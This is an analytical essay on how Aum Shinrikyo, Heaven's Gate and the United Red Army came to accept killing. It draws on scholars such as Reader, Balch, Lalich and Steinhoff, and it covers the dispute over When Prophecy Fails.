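The concealment of Majima's death seems a more likely turning point than the death itself. Religious communities, like armies and sports clubs, have survived fatal accidents in training. But once Aum's leaders had hidden the death, a member who simply wanted to leave could send them to prison, and after Taguchi's murder they had far more to hide. Each crime made it riskier to admit the earlier ones. A review of Reader's first book on Aum, *A Poisonous Cocktail* (1996), adds that the crimes must have isolated the people who committed them and bound them to one another.

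### How "poa" came to mean killing

The Tibetan word *poa* refers to the transfer of a person's consciousness at death. Buddhists in East Asia commonly believe that a priest's rituals can help a dead person towards a better rebirth, and Asahara performed such rituals for dead members and for members' relatives. Aum called its funeral service the "Poa System". Under the teaching that justified murder, the guru could also improve a living person's next life by having them killed.

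At Asahara's trial, the prosecution argued that he had told followers in a seminar on 4 January 1987 that killing on a guru's orders could be right, and that they had later acted on this teaching. In a 2001 book, the scholar of religion Hiromi Shimada doubted that Asahara had taught anything of the kind so early, and thought that he had developed the doctrine to rationalise the murder of Taguchi. Reader similarly thinks that Asahara reinterpreted poa after Majima's death and Taguchi's murder to explain them both.

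Watanabe found the disputed seminar on the donated tapes, and the prosecution had quoted it correctly. When a follower asked what perfect merit was, Asahara told a story about the Buddhist master Tilopa, who sent the souls of live fish to a higher world by cooking them. He then said that a teacher had ordered the Tibetan saint Milarepa to kill a robber, and that Milarepa had advanced spiritually by obeying. Some disciples would die or kill for their guru, he said, and for them even murder could become merit. He claimed that he had killed on a guru's orders in a past life. He said that when a guru gives such an order, the victim's time to die has come and the disciple's act sends the victim on at the best moment, and nobody in the audience sounds disturbed on the tape.

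On the tape, Asahara described the idea two years before Taguchi died, so he did not invent it to excuse that murder. But he was answering a question with stories about saints and past lives, and he ended by recommending the safe course of following the Buddha's precepts against killing, stealing and lying. The stories came from two Japanese books on Tibetan Buddhism. Early members had studied one of the books in a reading group, so the idea was familiar to members long before anyone needed it to justify a killing.

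The sermons of 1989 justify killing by the victim's future sins, which the 1987 answer on the tape had not mentioned. On 24 September, Asahara described a man who would commit so many sins in the rest of his life that he would fall into hell. He said that if an enlightened person had this man killed, an ordinary observer would see a murder, but a wise one would see that both killer and victim had gained. Shimada, who dates similar teaching to 7 April 1989, had noticed that the prosecution's quotation did not mention future sins. The justification for killing Taguchi also depended on them. Asahara believed that Taguchi would have spent ages in hell for damaging the truth if he had been allowed to speak, and that killing him therefore rescued him.

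When Taguchi was murdered, the leaders knew the word "poa" and had a rough idea of what it meant, but the full doctrine came later. Watanabe's 2009 article reports that before the murder, someone asked a meeting of leaders whether they could "poa" a person if the guru told them to, and the main leaders agreed. His 1996 article suggests that Asahara preached the doctrine more explicitly after the murder because he had to calm the killers. The table below lists Asahara's teachings alongside the group's acts, using dates from Watanabe's two articles and the World Religions and Spirituality Project.

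| Date | What Asahara taught | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 1987 | Killing on a guru's orders can earn merit and send the victim to a higher world | No known deaths |
| August 1988 | Aum can save the world and turn Japan into Shambhala | Opened the Fuji headquarters |
| Autumn 1988 | Disciples must practise harder | Beat reluctant members; hid Majima's death |
| February 1989 | Leaders must be ready to "poa" on command | Killed Taguchi |
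| April to September 1989 | Killing a person who would otherwise sin benefits both killer and victim | Won legal recognition in August |
| 4 November 1989 | Opponents of Aum are enemies of the truth | Killed the Sakamoto family |
| March to April 1990 | Humanity as a whole needs poa, and only a few can be saved | Tried and failed to carry out a mass killing in Tokyo |
| 1993 to early 1994 | Killing and theft are permissible in the service of truth | Killed a dissident; attacked opponents |
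| 27 June 1994 | Aum has its own government, with Asahara as sacred ruler | Released sarin in Matsumoto |
| 20 March 1995 | The subway attack was poa | Released sarin in Tokyo |

Shimada also claimed that Asahara preached in favour of killing only while Aum was seeking legal recognition. The September sermon does not fit this claim, because Aum had gained recognition on 25 August.

### The Sakamoto family and the election

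In the summer of 1989 the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto began representing parents whose children had disappeared into Aum's communes. He was preparing to accuse the group of fraud over its "blood initiation", in which members paid a million yen to drink what Aum described as the guru's blood. In October the magazine *Sunday Mainichi* ran a series on "Aum Shinrikyo's Insanity", and the families formed an association. Three senior members of Aum visited Sakamoto at his office on 31 October. Four days later, disciples killed him, his wife and their infant son at home on Asahara's orders.

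One of the killers was Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who had risen quickly in the group. He later said that the order had made him feel elated. Reader attributes this to Aum's belief that only a spiritually advanced person could perform poa, which led Nakagawa to take the order as a sign of the guru's high regard. A disciple who refused would have been rejecting that recognition as well as disobeying. Nakagawa's testimony is more credible than much of what disciples said in court because it did not help him.

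The victims were now outsiders, and one was a child. According to the prosecution's opening statement, Asahara widened the class of people who could be killed. At first it included only Aum's opponents. He later added their families, on the grounds that living on money earned by obstructing the truth was also a sin. From about April 1990 he included everyone, because he held that all modern people were piling up bad karma. The second category would cover Sakamoto's wife and son, but it is unclear from the statement whether Asahara described it before or after their deaths.

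Aum denied any involvement, and the police did not find the bodies until 1995, so it must have seemed to the leaders that murder had worked.

Aum's leaders decided at a meeting on 25 July 1989 that religious work alone would not save the world, and the group put up twenty-five candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990. All of them lost, including Asahara, who received 1,783 votes. Newspapers mocked the campaign, and many renunciants sent out to canvass ran away. Watanabe reports that Asahara at first spoke of dissolving Aum. He instead blamed a conspiracy and tightened his control over the members who remained.

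In March Asahara told leaders that humanity could be saved only through poa. In April he invited followers to the remote island of Ishigaki, warning that a comet threatened the world. About 1,270 people went, believing they were sheltering from the comet, and the number of renunciants rose from about 300 to 800 that month. According to the chronology in Watanabe's 2009 article, the leaders had arranged the trip to get members out of Tokyo before a mass killing they were planning there, but the plan failed.

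### From the election to the subway

Asahara kept moving up his predicted date for the final war. His first apocalyptic books placed it early in the twenty-first century, but he later predicted it for 1999, then 1997, then 1995. Yoshihiro Inoue, a senior disciple, said after his arrest that members treated these prophecies as tasks to carry out rather than as forecasts.

The two sarin attacks had practical motives. In June 1994 Aum was fighting a lawsuit over its building in Matsumoto. The attack there targeted the judges, who survived, but it killed seven other people, and the court postponed the case indefinitely. In March 1995 Asahara learned that the police were about to raid Aum, and on 18 March he ordered the attack on the subway lines that served the government district. Ian Reader thinks the subway attack was more likely an attempt to disrupt the police than the first battle of a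 cosmic war.

When the attackers returned, Asahara told them that the attack was poa and instructed them to recite a blessing ten thousand times. As Watanabe points out, Asahara was applying the doctrine of salvation to an attack meant to delay a police search. As with the earlier killing of Taguchi, the leaders killed to protect themselves, and the doctrine allowed the killers to believe that they had helped their victims.

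### The inner circle and everyone else

At its peak Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, but only about 1,100 were renunciants and far fewer knew about the crimes. Courts convicted more than a hundred people. Aum kept its parts separate, and even many senior members do not seem to have known the extent of the weapons programme. From June 1994 it had twenty-two "ministries", each under a senior disciple who answered to Asahara.

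A small circle that included doctors and scientists planned and carried out the violence. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says they competed for Asahara's favour, and that some tried to please him by suggesting new targets for poa. Anyone who objected would have been competing with colleagues trying to look more devoted.

Ordinary members did not know about the murders, but they had heard much of the reasoning behind them. Asahara preached to members on the benefits of killing in 1989, mentioned sarin in a sermon in April 1993, and had followers sing songs praising sarin. Many probably took this as symbolic. After the leaders began to confess in 1995, between 80 and 90 per cent of members left. This suggests that most had never agreed to murder, although the arrests and public disgrace would have driven many away in any case.

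Aum's leaders needed a few dozen disciples who would act and a large membership that would supply money, labour and respectability without asking questions, rather than 10,000 people who accepted killing. At Jonestown, by contrast, the whole community rehearsed its own death and people promised in public to kill.

### How isolated Aum was

Isolation, in the sense of distance from the outside world, explains little about Aum. Most members lived at home, and the group published books and magazines, took over an engineering company and opened branches in New York and Moscow. In September 1991 Asahara appeared in a televised debate with a rival religion, and Shimazono writes that many viewers thought Aum had won. In the autumn of 1992 he lectured at several prestigious universities.

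The disciples closest to the killings were often the ones who dealt with outsiders. The three who visited Sakamoto shortly before his murder had also gone to a television network to stop it from broadcasting criticism of Aum. They knew well what outsiders thought of the group. The timing also fits the theory poorly, since Majima died within about two months of the opening of the Fuji headquarters, and Aum did not begin its large complex at Kamikuishiki until 1991.

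Renunciants were much more isolated. They cut off their families, and some spent days alone in a room watching videos of Asahara. Others repeated a vow of loyalty for sixteen to twenty hours a day. New members had a tape that repeated the sentence "My doubts are illusions caused by earthly desire." Shimazono thinks that weak ties between members mattered as much as the break with society. Members each worked on their own liberation and looked to the guru for guidance, so they had few independent friendships or local groups that could have resisted him.

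Secrecy also isolated the leaders, even though they could speak to journalists and professors every week. They could not ask any of these outsiders whether it was right to kill Taguchi, and the only people who knew enough to give an opinion had taken part in the cover-up or owed their positions to Asahara.

Some of Aum's harshest methods of control came too late to explain its first murders. It began giving members LSD and other drugs in initiations in 1994, and that November, five years after the killing of the Sakamotos, it began using electric shocks to erase memories. Reader's *In the aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo*, written for Radicalisation Research, rejects "mind control" as an explanation altogether. Reader sees the disciples as sincere people who had found successful careers empty and who helped build up Asahara's authority over them.

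### Asahara, his enemies and his mission

Ian Reader looks for the main causes of Aum's violence inside the group. He argues that Asahara had promised to save the world by a deadline but could not attract enough followers to do it, because few young Japanese wanted to fast in a commune. Asahara blamed the public for rejecting the truth and decided that people deserved to be punished for it. Meanwhile, the pressure on disciples to advance led to beatings, a death, a cover-up and a murder, and the leaders came to see anyone who might expose them as an agent of evil.

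The order of events supports much of this. Beatings began in 1988, and both Majima and Taguchi died before Sakamoto took up the parents' case or *Sunday Mainichi* published its articles. In a 1995 article, written before the trials, Shimazono traced Aum's closed and hostile outlook largely to its conflicts with society in 1989 and 1990. He thought that violent "ascetic practice" had begun several years later, but according to the confessions, the violence began before those conflicts.

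Aum's mission was failing only against Asahara's own target of 30,000 enlightened people. Between 1986 and late 1989, the group grew from a few dozen followers to about 4,000, which most new religions would consider a great success. That growth may have been just as dangerous as the missed target, because a group with thousands of members, a new headquarters and an application for legal status had much more to lose from a trainee's death than a yoga class with fifteen students would have.

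Outside opposition influenced the choice of victims and the timing of attacks. Sakamoto died two weeks after the families formed their association, the Matsumoto attack was meant to stop a court case, and the subway attack followed news of a police raid. Opponents also gave Asahara material for his stories of persecution, though Reader found that behind each supposed persecution "one can discern an Aum-generated cause". Aum did not become peaceful when hostility eased. Between late 1990 and 1992, several commentators defended the group and its public image improved, but work continued in the secret laboratories. The leaders still feared that someone would discover the murders.

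Explanations based on Asahara's character start with his childhood. He had some sight at a school for the blind, and former schoolmates reportedly said he used it to dominate them. He tried to win a class election with bribes, and blamed a teacher when he lost. Courts fined him in 1976 for causing an injury and in 1982 for selling fake medicines. These stories closely resemble his later conduct, but reporters collected many of them after the subway attack, so hindsight may have shaped them. A domineering character also does not explain why he began beating people only in 1988, or why a doctor was pleased to be told to kill.

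Asahara gave the orders, and Reader holds him chiefly responsible. A different leader could have reported Majima's death, let Taguchi leave, or gone through with dissolving Aum after the election.

Lifton believed guru and disciple depended on each other, so Asahara could remain a guru only as long as his disciples treated him as one. Watanabe, who helped Lifton with his research, reports that Lifton applied this idea to Asahara's behaviour in prison. At a hearing on 18 October 1996, Asahara shook violently while his lawyers cross-examined Inoue, the disciple who had turned against him most openly. Back in his cell, he wept, shouted, and recited his disciples' names until the next morning. He soon began refusing to see his lawyers, and in later years he hardly spoke. Lifton suspected losing his disciples had caused a real collapse, while others believed Asahara was pretending to avoid execution.

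## Heaven's Gate and what observers inside such groups saw

Most accounts of life inside Peoples Temple and Aum come from people who already knew about the deaths that followed. For Heaven's Gate, there are also notes by two outsiders who had no idea that anyone would die. Robert Balch, a sociologist at the University of Montana, and his student David Taylor joined in the autumn of 1975, more than twenty-one years before the deaths, and lived in the group while pretending to be believers.

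Sociologists call this method covert participant observation. The observer joins a group under false pretences, takes part in its daily life and secretly takes notes. Balch and Taylor, who wrote theirs in toilet cubicles, argued in *Seekers and Saucers* (1977) that they had no other way to get accurate information, because members gave reporters an agreed line and lived quite differently among themselves. The method has drawbacks. The people observed cannot consent, other researchers cannot check the notes against their own, and an observer who acts like a believer may strengthen other people's belief. Balch put up posters for the group and sat beside its speakers as a "buffer" against hostile thoughts, according to the journalist Tim Cornwell, who profiled him for *Times Higher Education* after the deaths.

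The observers stayed for seven weeks. Six months later they traced 37 people who had left, told them about the deception, and interviewed the 31 who were willing to talk. None of the other six gave the deception as a reason for refusing.

### The leaders and their first followers

Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles met in 1972 and opened a centre for astrology and spiritual healing, which soon closed. In 1973 they left Houston, convinced that they were the two witnesses whose death and resurrection the Book of Revelation foretells. They failed to return a hired car, Nettles committed credit card fraud, and both went to prison. The World Religions and Spirituality Project suggests that Applewhite worked out much of his teaching during his six months in prison, and that it then focused less on the occult and more on UFOs.

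Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles taught that heaven was a physical place, the "Next Level", which people reached by spacecraft. They expected their enemies to kill them within weeks, after which they would rise from the dead and board a ship. Their followers would board alive, their bodies biologically changed by giving up every human attachment. The doctrine therefore included death from the start, but only a temporary death for the two leaders.

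Their first followers joined at a meeting in Los Angeles in April 1975. That September about 200 people came to hear them at Waldport, Oregon. Around 35 joined and left their ordinary lives, and their disappearance made the national news. Balch and Taylor joined shortly afterwards. They estimated that the group had about 150 members at its height, and probably never more than 200.

### How people joined and left

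Members had to give up their jobs, homes, families and friends, but the group put little effort into persuading people to join. Speakers presented the message in fifteen or twenty minutes, and once in just three minutes. Anyone interested could come to a second meeting the next day. Balch and Taylor never saw members use "hard-sell" tactics. Speakers often refused to explain what members ate or where their money came from, because the leaders wanted people to decide on the message alone.

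Most recruits decided to join after less than six hours' contact with the group. They then had to reach its camp by themselves. One set of recruits had four days to get to a post office 800 miles away, where someone had written directions to the camp in the Zip Code book. All nine people who had decided to join that day arrived on time.

These recruits had hardly met any members before joining, although sociologists at the time thought that people joined such groups because they had made friends with members. Balch and Taylor thought they joined because most were already "seekers", part of a loose network of people who took reincarnation and flying saucers for granted and admired anyone who tried one teaching after another. Many also had little to lose. One man had given up his record collection, his tools and his girlfriend, but said he had given up others before. A significant minority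 did leave good jobs or comfortable homes, and some left small children.

The same open-mindedness made it easy to leave. As in most such groups, newcomers often dropped out, usually in the first week because they were lonely or missed people outside. Members who later lost faith tended to say they had learned what they could and it was time to move on. All the former members Balch and Taylor interviewed described their time in the group as a good experience.

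The leaders were absent for much of the fieldwork. About a month after the Oregon meeting, they divided their followers into travelling "families" of about fourteen people and went into hiding. Most of these followers never saw the leaders again. Within weeks, most families had either replaced the spokesmen the leaders had appointed or abolished the post, and most members preferred to give everyone an equal voice.

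These findings count against the idea that the leaders brainwashed recruits into joining. They are weaker evidence about why some people stayed for two decades, because the fieldwork took place when the group was at its loosest.

### Doubts that members kept to themselves

The leaders liked to say they had no rules, but they gave members "guidelines", which most followed closely. Members were not to have contact with outsiders, talk about the past or burden others with their doubts. Each had a partner, usually of the opposite sex, who was supposed to stay close by day and night. The pairing was meant to produce "friction" that would make members aware of their human failings.

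Balch (1980), in *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult*, described how much disbelief members concealed. His own partner confessed that she never felt any contact with the Next Level, but she kept reporting messages from it at meetings. Other members were shocked when she left. The day before one of the largest public meetings, the couple chosen to speak said they were going off to meditate but went to a Robert Redford film. The woman then helped run the camp for new recruits although she no longer believed, because she did not think she had the right to turn others against the leaders. Her partner, whom many considered one of the most devout members, was a former piano tuner who kept his tools in his car in case he needed to work again.

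Balch concluded that people who join such a group first learn to act like believers. Conviction comes later, if at all, and rises and falls. He admitted that these performances had fooled him too. At Jonestown, where dissidents could be drugged or confined, Tish Leroy hid her doubts. Members of the group Balch studied faced no such punishment, but a guideline against sharing doubts was enough to make each of them think the others were more certain than they really were.

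Some people also stayed because of what they had already given up. A 58-year-old man who had left his wife and home arrived in camp and thought he was at the mercy of "a bunch of flakes", but he stayed for a while because he had burned too many bridges. This simple form of escalation of commitment began within hours of his arrival.

### The Class

On 21 April 1976, Applewhite and Nettles announced that the "Harvest is closed" and stopped taking recruits. That summer they gathered their followers at a remote camp near Laramie, Wyoming. They called the new arrangement "the Class". The leaders were now "Older Members" of the Next Level, and their followers were students. In *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, the sociologist Janja Lalich (2004) treats the Class as the point when a loose movement became a disciplined organisation. She interviewed former members and relatives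 and studied the group's writings and recordings.

Lalich dates the departure of about half the members to the start of the Class, while the World Religions and Spirituality Project puts it a few months earlier, in late 1975. Rules covered almost everything the remaining members did. At one stage they reported to a central post every twelve minutes in case a leader needed something. They wore hoods over their heads and faces for long periods, and during "tomb time" they went for days without speaking to one another. Rules set the diameter of a pancake and the amount of toothpaste on a brush. Applewhite updated a book of procedures every day, and members confessed their lapses at "slippage meetings". They could not read newspapers, watch television or telephone their parents. They took new names ending in "-ody", which Applewhite said were the names of children.

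The leaders seldom gave direct orders. They explained what they thought or what they planned to do, then told their followers to decide for themselves. Lalich calls this an "illusion of choice" because everyone knew which decision the leaders wanted.

None of these rules concerned death or violence, but members who asked all day what an Older Member would want got a lot of practice in setting aside their own judgement. The people most likely to object had already left. By the end of the 1970s only a few dozen members remained. The group had become so secretive that Balch stopped following it in the early 1980s, so no independent observer was watching when its teaching about death changed.

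### Nettles's death and the change of doctrine

Nettles died of cancer in 1985, although the group had promised its members an escape from death. *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides* (Balch and Taylor, 2002) points out that she and Applewhite had originally taught that people could enter the Kingdom of Heaven only in a living body. Applewhite now told his students that Nettles had left her body behind to reach the Next Level, where she was waiting for them. When he lectured, he kept an empty white chair beside him for her.

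This explanation preserved the belief that Nettles was in heaven, but it meant that a person could get there without a body. Balch told Cornwell that suicide "just didn't fit" Applewhite's early writings, and that Nettles's death had made the group rethink how its members would leave the planet. The new doctrine allowed the group to justify suicide but did not make it urgent, since twelve more years passed before the deaths.

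Members also came to think that they, like their leaders, were beings from the Next Level who had taken over human bodies. Lalich thinks this idea bound them to the group perhaps more than any other. It explained why they had felt out of place in their earlier lives, and it meant that their bodies had never really belonged to them.

The group began to seek public attention again in the early 1990s. In May 1993 it announced in *USA Today* that the Earth was about to be "spaded under" and made a "final offer" to anyone who wanted to leave. About twenty people responded. Some members were taking medication to suppress sexual desire, and a few, including Applewhite, had themselves castrated. The group wrote on a poster in August 1994 that "the shedding of our borrowed human bodies may be required". It also posted messages on the internet, and their poor reception discouraged members further.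 Despite the ban on news, members heard what outsiders thought of them and took it as a sign that humanity was beyond saving.

In October 1996 the group rented the mansion near San Diego. By then or soon afterwards, it had redefined "suicide" as refusing the Next Level when it was offered. In February 1997 members announced on their website that the Hale-Bopp comet was the sign they had been waiting for, and the 39 deaths followed in March.

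Applewhite had met Nettles twenty-five years before the deaths, and the two had recruited their first followers almost twenty-two years before. Those who died were between 26 and 72 years old, with an average age of 47, and some had been waiting for a spacecraft for more than twenty years.

### Willing deaths or bounded choice

In 2002 Balch and Taylor concluded that the group's decision to commit suicide was "neither prompted by an external threat nor implemented through coercion". The religion scholar Benjamin Zeller quotes and largely accepts this conclusion in *Anatomy of a mass suicide*, a Salon excerpt from his 2014 book on Heaven's Gate. Balch and Taylor think members died willingly because suicide made sense within beliefs that had changed little since the 1970s. They add that the less committed members had left, and that those who remained believed in a conspiracy against them.

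Investigators found no signs of a struggle, and the members seemed excited in their farewell videos. The videos may be misleading, because during his fieldwork in 1975 Balch saw members display a certainty they did not feel. The behaviour of people who had a chance to avoid suicide is better evidence. Several members left after the group began to consider suicide, one of them shortly before the deaths. The two absent members who later killed themselves no longer had a leader to command them or a group to watch them.

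The timing of the deaths, in 1997, is harder to explain. Members had long expected government agents to kill them and so free their souls. Zeller believes the lack of persecution mattered most, because it left them without a way to depart. But nobody had persecuted them in the previous twenty years either. The comet and Applewhite's health fit the date better. He had severe heart disease and had told at least some of his followers that he was dying. Catherine Wessinger argues that his death would have threatened their salvation, because they believed they could reach the Next Level only through him. Zeller replies that the group had survived Nettles's death and that a senior student could have taken over. But the group still had Applewhite after Nettles died, and his death would have left it without either founder.

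Lalich also rejects the idea that the members were insane. She accepts that suicide seemed reasonable to them, and tries to explain how it came to seem their only option. In her account, followers have an emotional bond with a charismatic leader and share a belief system that promises salvation and prescribes exactly how they must change to earn it. Explicit rules control their behaviour, and the example and pressure of other members influence how they think. Together these four conditions form a "self-sealing system", in which members explain away any evidence against the group. The most devoted eventually police their own thoughts and can no longer imagine a life outside it.

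Lalich calls this state "bounded choice". The term adapts the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people choose sensibly within the limits of what they know and can think through. A member still makes decisions, but only among the options that the group's worldview allows. One member wrote in a farewell statement that there would be nothing left for them on Earth once Applewhite had gone, and saw the alternative to dying as being left alone on a doomed planet.

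The two accounts disagree about whether such a decision was free. Balch and Taylor call it deliberate and willing. Lalich believes that a truly devoted member had only the choices "given" by the group. Zeller objects that "self-sealing" is too strong a term for a group that people kept leaving, and prefers to say that members bound themselves to Applewhite.

Lalich could answer that her theory covers only the most devoted members, and not those who left, but the theory would then be very difficult to test because nobody can identify the most devoted in advance. Balch's partner looked devoted until she left. Balch and Taylor's conclusion describes only the members' attitude at the end. A willing decision in 1997 may still have depended on twenty years of rules, separation from relatives and the departure of everyone who disagreed. No observer lived with the group in the 1990s to learn whether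 the people who died had private doubts, as so many members did in 1975.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

Balch and Taylor were two people in a group of about 150. The most famous study of this kind is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group they studied, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025).

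The group's leader, Dorothy Martin, was a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her handwriting. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning she wrote down what became known as the "Christmas message", according to which the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off.

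*When Prophecy Fails* reports that after the group's prediction failed, members who had shown little interest in recruiting contacted newspapers and tried to win converts. The book explains this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with events. It argues that believers who had given up a great deal, and who had other believers around them, would hold on to a failed prophecy and seek reassurance by spreading it. If so, a failed prediction could make a group more committed.

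The political scientist Thomas Kelly checked the story against Festinger's newly opened papers. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) found that the observers had taken an active part in the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and later faked messages from extraterrestrials. Martin took the arrival of Williams and a fellow observer as independent confirmation of her prophecy.

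Riecken also intervened on the night the prophecy failed. He mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, her leading male follower, went after him, and Riecken told him that he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead gave a passionate speech about belief, and Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin then "brightened up fantastically," Festinger noted, and wrote the Christmas message. Kelly infers that Riecken caused it. Martin had already produced one explanation that night, so she might have produced a second without him, but his intervention makes it impossible to know.

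Kelly also disputes the claim that recruiting increased after the prophecy failed. *When Prophecy Fails* says that no publisher had printed Laughead's first letter about the prophecy, but a magazine had printed it in September 1954 and a sequel in October. Martin's messages had been telling her to spread the news since April. Before the prophecy failed, she spent over an hour explaining it to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book treats this as part of a period with little recruiting. But it presents her hour-and-a-half lecture to an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the group's recruiting technique. Some of Kelly's other evidence is weaker. He quotes notes about eager recruiting on 18 and 19 December as proof that it came before the failure, but by then the saucers had already failed to arrive at the first appointed time.

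The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue, and the twenty-four volumes of her teachings compiled by her later followers contain no defense of the prediction. Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew this. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that this goes too far, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their UFO beliefs in general. Kelly replies that only belief in the specific prophecy should count. He is right that the book's thesis was about the specific prophecy, but Martin's career shows that a leader can drop a failed prediction and continue to claim the same special powers.

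The evidence does not support the idea that failure usually makes a group stronger. Kelly cites later studies of Pentecostals, Jehovah's Witnesses and a Baha'i sect, and none found that a failed prophecy led to more recruiting. Balch and two colleagues did the Baha'i study. Kelly adds that researchers are more likely to notice groups that outlive a failed prophecy than those that fall apart. The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on this case, because psychologists have also tested it in the laboratory.

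There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that people find it hard to doubt a belief for which they have given up a great deal. Laughead told Riecken, "I've cut every bridge", and said he could not afford to doubt. This is poor evidence by itself, because Riecken had asked him for reassurance. But the 58-year-old man in Balch's study gave much the same reason for staying.

The leaders of Heaven's Gate had never set an exact date for the spacecraft, so no single day proved them wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on evaporative cooling used *When Prophecy Fails* as a source, according to *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of Kelly's paper. Heaven's Gate is a better example of evaporative cooling, since its doubters left and a small, devoted group remained. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the people who stayed also changed their minds. Some of those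 who died in 1997 had joined hoping to board a spacecraft alive.

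## Educated and secular groups that went the same way

Educated people and people without a religion have also joined groups that came to accept killing. Trained scientists made the sarin for Aum, which, like Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate, promised its followers some form of salvation. The United Red Army was secular. Its members were Japanese Marxists who came out of the student movement, and in the winter of 1971–72 they killed twelve of their own comrades in about six weeks.

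### How the United Red Army reached the mountains

In Néojaponisme's *Dr. Patricia Steinhoff 3*, a 2007 interview, the sociologist Patricia Steinhoff traces the purge partly to the loss of the movement's first leaders. The Red Army Faction broke away from a student league in 1969. Its intellectual leader, Takaya Shiomi, had studied at Kyoto University, and whole student organisations from campuses shut down by protests joined him. That autumn the faction announced plans to form an underground army. Police then arrested 53 people at a mountain inn where members were learning to throw pipe bombs without injuring themselves. They arrested Shiomi in March 1970, and two weeks later nine other members hijacked an airliner to North Korea and were stranded there. Tsuneo Mori, still at large in Japan, eventually took over.

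Steinhoff considers this sequence common in movements that go underground. The founders, who built public support slowly, end up in prison or in hiding. The younger people who replace them joined during the violent phase and lack the founders' broader view of the movement's purpose. Police pressure therefore changed the group's leadership as well as frightening the remaining members.

In July 1971 Mori's faction merged with the Revolutionary Left, a small Maoist group under Hiroko Nagata. *Terror in Japan*, a Nippon.com article marking fifty years since the events, explains that each group had something the other needed. Mori's had cash from robbing financial institutions, and Nagata's had shotguns from a raid on a gun shop. Police were searching city flats for both groups, so they moved to the mountains. From late November they gathered at a base on Mount Haruna, north-west of Tokyo. Twenty-nine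 adults and a baby lived there at some point that winter.

One side, the Revolutionary Left, had already murdered two members in August 1971 who had run away from an earlier mountain base. As in Aum, the first people the group killed on purpose were members who wanted to leave. But nobody had yet proposed killing a loyal member for being weak.

### Self-criticism and "death by defeatism"

The purge began with a contest between the two leaders. Mori wanted control of the merged group, and Nagata responded by finding fault with the only woman on Mori's side. Mori answered that everyone had to become more thoroughly communist to win a "war of annihilation". After that, neither leader could easily call for leniency without looking less serious than the other. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has described similar contests of devotion in other groups.

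They used *sōkatsu*, a form of self-criticism. Members whom the leaders considered unfit to be revolutionary soldiers had to examine their failings in front of the others and overcome them. Mori added violence to speed up the process, and the leaders described beatings as a way of supporting self-criticism. This idea was familiar to student radicals. Rival factions had been attacking one another with iron pipes, supposedly to make their opponents reflect on their mistakes, though for a long time they had tacitly agreed not to kill.

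Those involved later described the first death as an accident. Mori was unhappy with the progress of a member named Atsuo Ozaki and made him box a much stronger opponent to toughen him up. The others then tied Ozaki upright to a doorpost and beat him on and off for two days. Wagamegane (2009), a blog, dates the first death to 31 December and the last to 12 February. Many victims died tied to posts in the freezing cold, and others from beatings or stab wounds. According to *Terror in Japan*, the last deaths were outright executions.

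The grounds for suspicion were broad. e-flux's *All That is Certain Vanishes Into Air* reports that even unspoken sexual desire for a comrade counted as a betrayal of the movement. The essay wrongly places the killings at the lodge where police later besieged the survivors, so its details need some caution. But it and Wagamegane both report that the leaders explained each death as *haibokushi*, "death by defeatism", meaning that the victim had died from a lack of revolutionary will.

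This explanation let the leaders justify the method whatever happened. They could say that *sōkatsu* had worked if a member survived and confessed convincingly, and that the member had been too weak for it if he or she died. Stopping would have meant admitting that the earlier victims had died for nothing and that the survivors had killed them, so each death probably made the next one harder to prevent.

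When the group assembled, it had no doctrine that required these deaths. In Steinhoff's account, Mori developed the ideology as he went along, blaming the victims for their weakness, which hid from the members what they were doing. The killings also defeated their stated purpose, because the group believed it was about to fight a war and lost twelve of its 29 adults before any fighting began.

### Why nobody stopped it

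Steinhoff told Néojaponisme that Mori was out of control and that nobody could stand up to him. He sat in front of the group's pile of guns throughout the purge, although the members never used guns on one another. She describes Nagata as Mori's enthusiastic supporter, whose own style had at first been gentler, and rejects the popular picture of her as a demonic woman who drove the purge.

Mori also forced members to take part in the violence. Anyone who held back might look weak and become the next victim. These conditions seem close to ideal for false enforcement, in which people who privately reject a norm punish others for breaking it so that they themselves look sincere. A horrified member had good reason to hit as hard as a believer. The two would have looked the same to others, so neither could tell how much support there was for stopping.

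Some members left the camp on errands and came back, so fear alone does not explain why members stayed. Steinhoff thinks they returned because they felt obliged to finish what the group had sent them to do, even though they could not oppose what was happening. She thinks this was partly Japanese, because Japanese groups at the time offered no good way to say "wait a minute", and that Americans would have walked out. Her chapter on the purge in *Japanese Social Organization* (Lebra, 1992) is more balanced. It concludes that Japanese ideas of authority and loyalty aggravated a conflict whose dynamics occur in groups everywhere.

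Jonestown supports the more balanced version. Nearly everyone there was American, and when Christine Miller did say "wait a minute", her neighbours shouted her down. Japanese habits of loyalty did not stop four members, including the baby's mother, from escaping one after another during the purge on Mount Haruna. Cold and hunger may have mattered as much as culture, and *Terror in Japan* lists both among the likely causes, along with incompetent leaders and unquestioning obedience.

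The violence came out of the group's efforts to improve its own members, as did the beatings in Peoples Temple and the first deaths in Aum. Steinhoff begins her explanation with the police, who had the group "pretty much cornered", and outside pressure does explain why the members were in mountain huts in winter. But the police did not know where to look for them at first, and the victims had not threatened to go to the police.

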